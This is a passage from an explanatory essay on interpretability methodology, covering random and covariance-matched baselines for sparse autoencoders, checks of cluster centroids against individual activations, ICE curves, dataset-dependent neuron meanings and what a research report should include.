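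For comparison with these figures, the closest of 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.24 to any given vector. The SAE clearly learned something about the true vectors, but most of its atoms were far from exact matches. The model is small and has unusually sparse MLPs, so the gap between atoms and true vectors may differ in ordinary language models.

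### Usefulness needs a different comparison

Some laboratories have judged SAEs mainly by whether they help with practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on such tasks and said it was giving SAE research lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues cite this update alongside AxBench, a steering benchmark on which simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

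*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 report by the interpretability company Goodfire on a narrower use of SAEs, in which probes built on SAE latents are used to detect personal information in a production system at Rakuten. Such a detector can be useful even if some of its latents are blends, as long as it works on new texts.

The relevant comparison for a claim of this kind is with the best simpler tool, such as a probe trained directly on activations, rather than with a random network. An SAE could easily outperform a frozen dictionary and still do worse than that probe. Even if the probe is better at detecting a known property, the SAE could be valuable for suggesting properties that nobody had thought to look for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts this sort of exploratory work from its framework because the work is meant to generate hypotheses that researchers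 can then test separately.

### Choosing a baseline

The right baseline removes only the property the claim is about. If it removes too much, almost any result will beat it. If Heap and colleagues had used only their noise control, the trained network would have beaten it easily, and they would have missed how interpretable the latents of random networks are.

| Baseline | Removes | Keeps | Tests whether |
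|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | What the network learned | Architecture and inputs | Training produced the result |
| Frozen dictionary | Part of what the SAE learned | The trained network's activations | Learning that part improved the result |
| Shuffled labels | The link between inputs and labels | Activations and label frequencies | A probe or mean difference reflects the property |
| Separately shuffled coordinates | Relations between units | The values of each unit | The result depends on units varying together |
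| Random data with matched covariance | All structure beyond the mean and covariance | Mean and covariance | Clusters or sparse features go beyond simple correlations |

Researchers using random weights as a baseline have to decide how much of the network to randomise. Randomising one block of layers tests that block's contribution, while randomising the embeddings as well tests everything the model learned. Researchers can also use a partly trained version of the network to test claims about what emerged late in training. In each case, matching the scale of the learned weights makes the comparison fairer.

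To make random data with a matched covariance, one can calculate the mean m and covariance matrix Σ of the real activations, find a matrix L such that LLᵀ = Σ, and generate m + Lg, where g is a list of independent standard Gaussian random numbers. The result has the same principal components and explained variance as the real data, apart from sampling error. This baseline therefore can't test a claim based only on principal component analysis, but it works well for testing claims about clusters.

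For example, half the activations in the toy network from the first section are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). The matched Gaussian data lie along the same line but have a single peak at (0.5, 0.5). Shuffling the two coordinates separately produces points at all four corners of a square. The table gives the share of the variance that each summary explains.

| Data | One principal component | Two cluster centres |
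|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian with matched covariance | 100% | 64% |
| Coordinates shuffled separately | 50% | 50% |

Two centres explain 64 per cent of the variance (exactly 2/π) even in Gaussian data with no clusters. Finding 64 per cent in comparable real activations would therefore not be evidence of two groups, even though that is well above the 50 per cent from shuffled coordinates.

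Matching the covariance also matters for dictionaries. When Korznikov and colleagues drew frozen atoms from a distribution with the activations' covariance instead of uniformly from all directions, explained variance rose from 0.430 to 0.570. Some of what looks like feature learning may therefore come from pointing atoms towards the directions in which activations vary most.

Some baselines change nothing that the method measures. A random rotation of the activations preserves every distance and angle, so it leaves k-means clusters and t-SNE maps unchanged. But it mixes the individual neurons, so it is a good baseline for claims that particular neurons have meanings.

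Several of these tests take little compute. Researchers can rotate saved activations or shuffle labels without running the network again, and 20 random repetitions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. Training new SAEs takes longer, and Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each. They recommend training all three frozen variants alongside any new design and reporting the gap for every measure, instead of a single pass or fail.

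Random baselines can't establish which of several explanations is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network in which two units, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A, a circuit with only B, and a circuit with both all reproduce every output. All three could easily outperform a random network. Distinguishing them requires intervening on the units. For example, setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the full network output 1, but has no effect in the circuit with only B.

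Comparisons with random baselines can't rule out an aggregation artifact either. The blended atom (0.894, 0.447) from the worked example on SAEs exists because two features occur together. It would explain more variance than a random direction, even though no input points in that direction.

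## Checking a summary against single inputs

To rule out an aggregation artifact, researchers have to go back to individual inputs. Suppose a researcher clusters a language model's activations and finds a group of 200 that come from the names of cities. The researcher takes the group's centroid to be the model's representation of "city". Seven checks, in this order, help to show whether that is true of individual texts:

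1. Write down what the summary implies about a single input.
2. Find the real activations nearest to the summary.
3. Look at how the members of the group are spread.
4. Compare the centroid with the medoid.
5. Run the later layers on the summary and on the members.
6. Repeat the analysis on a second dataset.
7. Count the new inputs that behave as claimed.

### The claim and the nearest real activations

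"The centroid represents cities" is too vague to test. A testable version is that whenever a text names a city, the activation at that name has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the centroid, and removing the activation's component along the centroid makes the model less likely to predict words such as "mayor". Each text then either fits the claim or doesn't. The researcher should write the claim down before seeing the results, to avoid being tempted to adjust the threshold until most texts pass.

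The claim should also cover texts that don't name a city. Subtracting the overall mean from every activation first prevents their shared component from pushing almost any text past the threshold.

To find the nearest real activations, the researcher ranks all saved activations by their similarity to the centroid and reads the texts that produced the closest ones. The ranking takes seconds even for a million activations. The search should include activations outside the cluster, because the closest match may belong to another cluster.

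A search may fail to find a matching text because the dataset lacks one, even if the network could produce the activation. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) instead constructs texts whose activations point in a chosen direction. In a test on 512 SAE latents, the best of eight texts constructed for each latent activated it for 89 per cent of the latents. For 31 per cent, that text activated the latent more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens.

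But constructed texts can be unrepresentative. Only 38 per cent of held-out activating examples were recognised using descriptions of latents written from constructed texts, compared with 71 per cent using descriptions written from corpus texts. A constructed text whose activation resembles the summary shows that some input can produce such an activation, but ordinary text may never do so.

### Two different groups with the same mean

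Even the exact distance from a mean to the nearest real activation isn't enough to tell whether the mean is a good summary. Suppose all 200 activations have length 1. In case A, they form two tight groups of 100 at right angles. For example, half of the texts might use "Moscow" to mean the city, and the other half to mean the government, as in "Moscow rejected the offer". In case B, every pair of activations has a cosine similarity of 0.5.

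The squared length of the mean is the average of all 40,000 dot products between members, including each member's product with itself. In case A, half of these products are 1 and half are 0, so the average is 0.5. In case B, 200 are 1 and the rest are 0.5, so the average is 0.5025. The mean therefore has a length of about 0.71 in both cases.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the mean | 0.71 | 0.71 |
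| Cosine similarity of the mean with every member | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distance from the mean to every member | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Average cosine similarity between members | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Individual cosine similarities between members | 9,900 pairs near 1 and 10,000 near 0 | All 19,900 pairs at 0.5 |

In both cases, the mean points 45 degrees away from the nearest real activation. Any cutoff on that angle would therefore either reject both means or accept both.

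Some standard measures of a cluster's quality also fail to distinguish the two cases. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* scales each member of a group to length 1 and uses the length of their mean, c, to measure how well they agree. This length would be 0.71 in both cases. The paper combines c with the group's size n in the score log₁₀(nc²), which would be 2 in both. The score predicts fairly well whether a group's mean reappears when the method processes the data in a different order (rank correlation about 0.68), but a mean of two opposed groups can be just as repeatable as a mean of one. The method would normally split case A, because it limits how far each member can be from a real activation, but many clustering methods have no such limit.

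A histogram of the pairwise cosines has two peaks for A and one for B. For a large group, a few thousand random pairs are enough. The histogram can miss a small subgroup, since 1 per cent of the members contribute to only about 2 per cent of the pairs. It also ignores vector length, so the researcher should plot the lengths separately.

### A mean that no input matches can still be right

Case B could arise from a single concept with a lot of noise. Suppose each activation is

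x_i = √0.5 c + √0.5 u_i

where c is a direction that all the texts share and u_i is one that only text i has. All these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the dot product of any two activations is 0.5. Here c might stand for "city", and u_i for the particular city and the sentence around it.

Averaging the 200 activations keeps the shared part, which lies along c, at length 0.71 and shrinks the private parts to a combined length of 0.71/√200, or about 0.05. The mean therefore has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with c. Every text names a particular city in a particular sentence, so no text produces c alone, but the mean matches almost exactly what the texts have in common.

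Whether the average is a sound summary depends on the claim it is used to support. It may help explain why the model treats a word as a city, but it can't explain why the model answers "France" for one city and "Japan" for another. The parts of the activations specific to each city look like noise in the average, but later layers may depend on them.

In case A too, the histogram doesn't show whether the mean is a good summary, so the researcher has to find out what the later layers do. If a later layer only adds up the activation's components along the two groups' directions, the sum is 1 for every member and for the mean. The mean is then a good summary of what that layer uses, even though the activations form two groups.

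### Comparing the centroid with the medoid

The medoid is a real activation, so the researcher can read the text that produced it. In case A, it belongs to one of the two groups, so its cosine similarity is 1 with 99 members and 0 with the other 100, which reveals the split. In case B, its similarity is 0.5 with every other member, so it represents them less well than the centroid does. Its text also has details of its own that have nothing to do with the group.

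Finding the exact medoid requires computing the distance between every pair of activations. This is quick for 200 activations, but 100,000 activations require about five billion distances. A random sample usually gives a good enough substitute. Comparing the summary with the medoid can miss a third or fourth subgroup, because the medoid comes from only one. Reading several other members picked at random can help reveal the rest.

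There is some evidence that centroids, the means of clusters, can be more useful than real activations. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested clusters as detectors for 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. It represented each cluster either by its centroid or by its exemplar, the real activation that started the cluster. For each concept, it chose the best cluster on 144 labelled texts and tested it on 72 others. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. With the setting that worked best, centroids scored 0.937 and exemplars 0.832.

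Means also did better at the other four settings, though by as little as 0.016. We would expect this if many clusters resembled case B. But an exemplar is whichever activation arrived first, so a medoid might have done better. A direction can also detect a concept without the network using that direction.

### Running the later layers on the mean and on the members

A researcher can test a mean activation directly by substituting it for one text's activation, running the remaining layers, and comparing the output with the output from each activation that was averaged. Comparing with each output separately matters because an average of the outputs could hide the same differences as an average of the activations.

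Case A works like the toy network in the first section. The unit that adds the two numbers gives the same output on the mean as on the members, but the unit that compares them responds only to the mean, so the mean misrepresents how that unit handles all 200 inputs. In case B, a unit that computes ReLU(c · x − 0.5) gives 0.21 on the mean and on every member. If the other units that matter for the claim behave similarly, the mean is a sound summary for that claim.

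A mean can show the right concept but exaggerate its strength, because many language models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer. In case B, rescaling the mean to length 1 raises its "city" part from 0.71 to nearly 1, and the unit's output from 0.21 to 0.50.

Removing only the direction of the mean from each real activation avoids replacing the private parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a method of this kind called amnesic probing. For an activation h and a direction w, it computes

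h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

and measures how the model's behaviour changes. If "mayor" becomes less likely after this removal but not after the removal of a random direction, the model probably uses the direction on that text. If nothing changes, the model may still use it, because another pathway can carry the same information.

The outputs can also agree for the wrong reason, if the mean activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues acknowledged that they had no principled way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that a distance measure responds to both, and that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. Recording activations in the intermediate layers helps, because a unit that responds to the mean but to none of the members is a warning sign.

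Each replacement in these tests takes one partial run of the model, so a few hundred take little compute. Inserting the medoid as well shows how much of any change comes simply from replacing one text's activation with something else. A summary meant to replace activations on every input also needs the stand-in test that Friedman and colleagues used, including on unfamiliar inputs.

### Individual curves beneath an average

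When the summary is an average effect, the equivalent check is to plot the effect on each input, as statisticians already do with partial dependence plots. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one input variable changes. For each value of that variable, the researcher sets the variable to that value in every record, leaves the other variables unchanged and averages the predictions. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting a separate curve for each record, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The partial dependence plot is the average of these curves.

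They demonstrated the difference with 1,000 simulated records that followed the rule

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if X₃ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. When X₂ rises by 1, Y falls by 5 in about half of the records and rises by 5 in the rest. The average curve of a model fitted to these data was nearly flat, as if X₂ had no effect. The individual curves clearly rose or fell.

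The same thing happened with real data on house prices in Boston. On average, the age of an area's homes had little effect on the predicted price. But when Goldstein and colleagues shifted all the curves to start from the same point, some rose and others fell, with differences of up to about 14 per cent of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by number of rooms showed that predictions tended to rise with age in areas where homes had more rooms and fall elsewhere, which may explain the differences. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, from the widely used software library scikit-learn, explains how to draw the individual curves together with their average.

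ICE curves share a weakness with interventions on activations, because they can pass through combinations of values that no record contains. Goldstein and colleagues mark each record's actual value with a dot, so readers can see which parts of a curve are extrapolation.

One way to check a steering vector on single inputs is to plot the model's score against the steering strength for each prompt. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a forum post, describes a gun-rights dataset in which the average score rose smoothly although the score fell for a significant fraction of the prompts, as Tan and colleagues also found. In its second example, an SAE latent seemed important for indirect object identification when its effect was averaged over all prompts, but its activations showed it was involved with only one of the two orders of the names.

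The post recommends reporting the variance along with the mean, which helps but isn't enough. Suppose one vector changes the score by +3 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. Another changes it by +5 on a fifth of the prompts and has no effect on the rest. Both have a mean effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, but only the first lowers the score on any prompt. The researcher can plot all the effects without further measurements, having already measured each one to calculate the mean.

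The plot can suggest false explanations, though. With enough ways of dividing the prompts, one will by chance seem to explain the variation. A division found on one set of prompts therefore needs testing on new ones.

### A neuron with a different meaning in each dataset

A pattern can hold for every input a researcher examines and still depend on the dataset those inputs came from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes this problem in BERT's neurons. The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can seem to share one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another, even though the neuron encodes something far more complex.

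Looking at directions (linear combinations of activations) instead of single neurons doesn't avoid this illusion. A clear pattern in the top-activating sentences from one dataset is therefore poor evidence that a neuron or direction has a single, simple meaning.

The paper attributes the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the narrow range of sentences in any one dataset. The sentences that activate a neuron most are those at the edge of the dataset in one direction. If similar sentences have similar activations, the sentences at that edge will often resemble one another, whatever the direction. A dataset of encyclopedia articles and a dataset of questions have different sentences at that edge, so the same neuron seems to mean something different in each.

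Using several datasets can expose the illusion. If a neuron appears to represent different concepts in two datasets, it may respond to both or to something more complex that includes them. The difference alone doesn't show which.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much results vary within one dataset, using automatically generated descriptions of SAE latents in two language models. They scored about 250 latents per model, changing the source of the texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording. In the smaller model, the average score on one common test was between 0.655 and 0.688 for all four text sources, which looks very stable.

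The scores of individual latents were not stable from one random draw to the next. On three of the four tests, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. On the most stable test, lasting differences between latents accounted for only 18 per cent of the variance across draws in one model and 7 per cent in the other. Comparing the wording of the descriptions didn't reveal this instability, because the descriptions remained similar even when the scores changed.

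A latent that responds to computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, so changing the dataset can reveal real specialisation. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between two general collections of web text, which specialisation can hardly explain. They recommend starting with repeated draws from one dataset, since these are easy to make and any disagreement between them must be noise. This step is worth taking even when a model performs well, because Gan and colleagues found in tests on tabular data that more accurate models did not have more stable interpretations.

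In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) makes the choice of inputs explicit. To study how neurons in a code-writing model respond to a construct such as a "for" loop, Wilam lists everything that can vary around it, including variable names, nesting and length. A program then generates prompts in which each factor varies as often as it does in a large collection of Python files. Wilam subtracts from each neuron's response its average response to the same word in other roles, such as inside a comment, and divides the result by the neuron's normal spread.

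The difference in results between two random draws of prompts from the same mixture of factors gives a unit of noise. Changing the mixture altered the results by a median of 2.34 of these units, so the choice of population mattered more than random sampling. The method still reports an average for each neuron, so a value of 2 could mean a response of 2 on every prompt, or 4 on half of them and 0 on the rest.

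### Counting inputs over the whole range of activity

A written description of a neuron or latent is also a summary, and researchers usually base it on the inputs that activate the unit most. According to *FADE* (2025), reading these inputs is still a common way to check a description. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used an AI model to judge whether individual neurons in image models had a single meaning, based on each neuron's top images. The AI model judged fewer neurons to have a single meaning as it saw more images, and the estimates only began to settle at about 20 images.

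*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) uses a broader sample, taking 1,000 texts from the top 1 per cent of a neuron's activations, sorting them into five clusters and describing each cluster separately. Earlier work had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM linked it to several things, including quantities, personal experiences and the words "a" and "an".

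The best of the five descriptions separated matching texts from non-matching ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. But descriptions taken from other neurons scored 0.65, because the best of five will often fit a little by luck. The method always produces five descriptions, and it leaves out the lower 99 per cent of activations.

A neuron's lower activations can have a different meaning from its higher ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares texts from the bottom, middle and top of a neuron's activation range and finds that their subject changes with the level. Its examples are qualitative, so they don't show how often this happens.

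A fair estimate of how often a description fits requires sampling from the whole range of a latent's activations and weighting each part of the range by how common it is. Suppose a description fits 95 per cent of the texts in the top 1 per cent of activations, but only 40 per cent of the others. It fits about 41 per cent of the texts overall, but someone who read only the top examples would think it almost perfect.

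The researcher also needs to count how many of the texts that fit the description activate the latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) does something similar without a description. A language model writes new texts that resemble a latent's activating examples, and the researchers measure how often the latent activates on them. This way, they can't mistake a bad description for an unreliable latent.

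Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If 24 texts contain no exceptions, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 12 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). With 300 texts, the upper limit is about 1 per cent.

Counting is often the most expensive check, because someone has to label new inputs or pay to have a language model label them. A random sample can also miss rare failures, so the worst cases are worth searching for separately. For circuits, the count should use either faithfulness on each prompt or circuits traced for single prompts.

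### What to report

A useful report on the city example might read as follows. The centroid comes from 200 activations in layer 12, each from a different news article picked at random from those that name a city. Their pairwise cosines range from 0.4 to 0.6, with a single peak at 0.5. Of 300 new texts that name a city, 264 (88 per cent; 95 per cent interval: 84 to 91) fit the claim written down beforehand. In 20 of the 36 exceptions, the city's name refers to a sports team. Of 300 texts without a city, 12 also pass the similarity threshold.

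The exceptions are the most informative part because they suggest how to narrow the claim. The researcher might say that the centroid represents cities as places and test this on new texts. A second line could give the results for another source, such as fiction, with its own sample size and exceptions.

If a language model wrote or scored the descriptions, the report should name the model and its version. Van der Ben and colleagues also ask for the number of random draws, how the examples were chosen, and at least one measure of stability. A researcher who used only one draw should say so.
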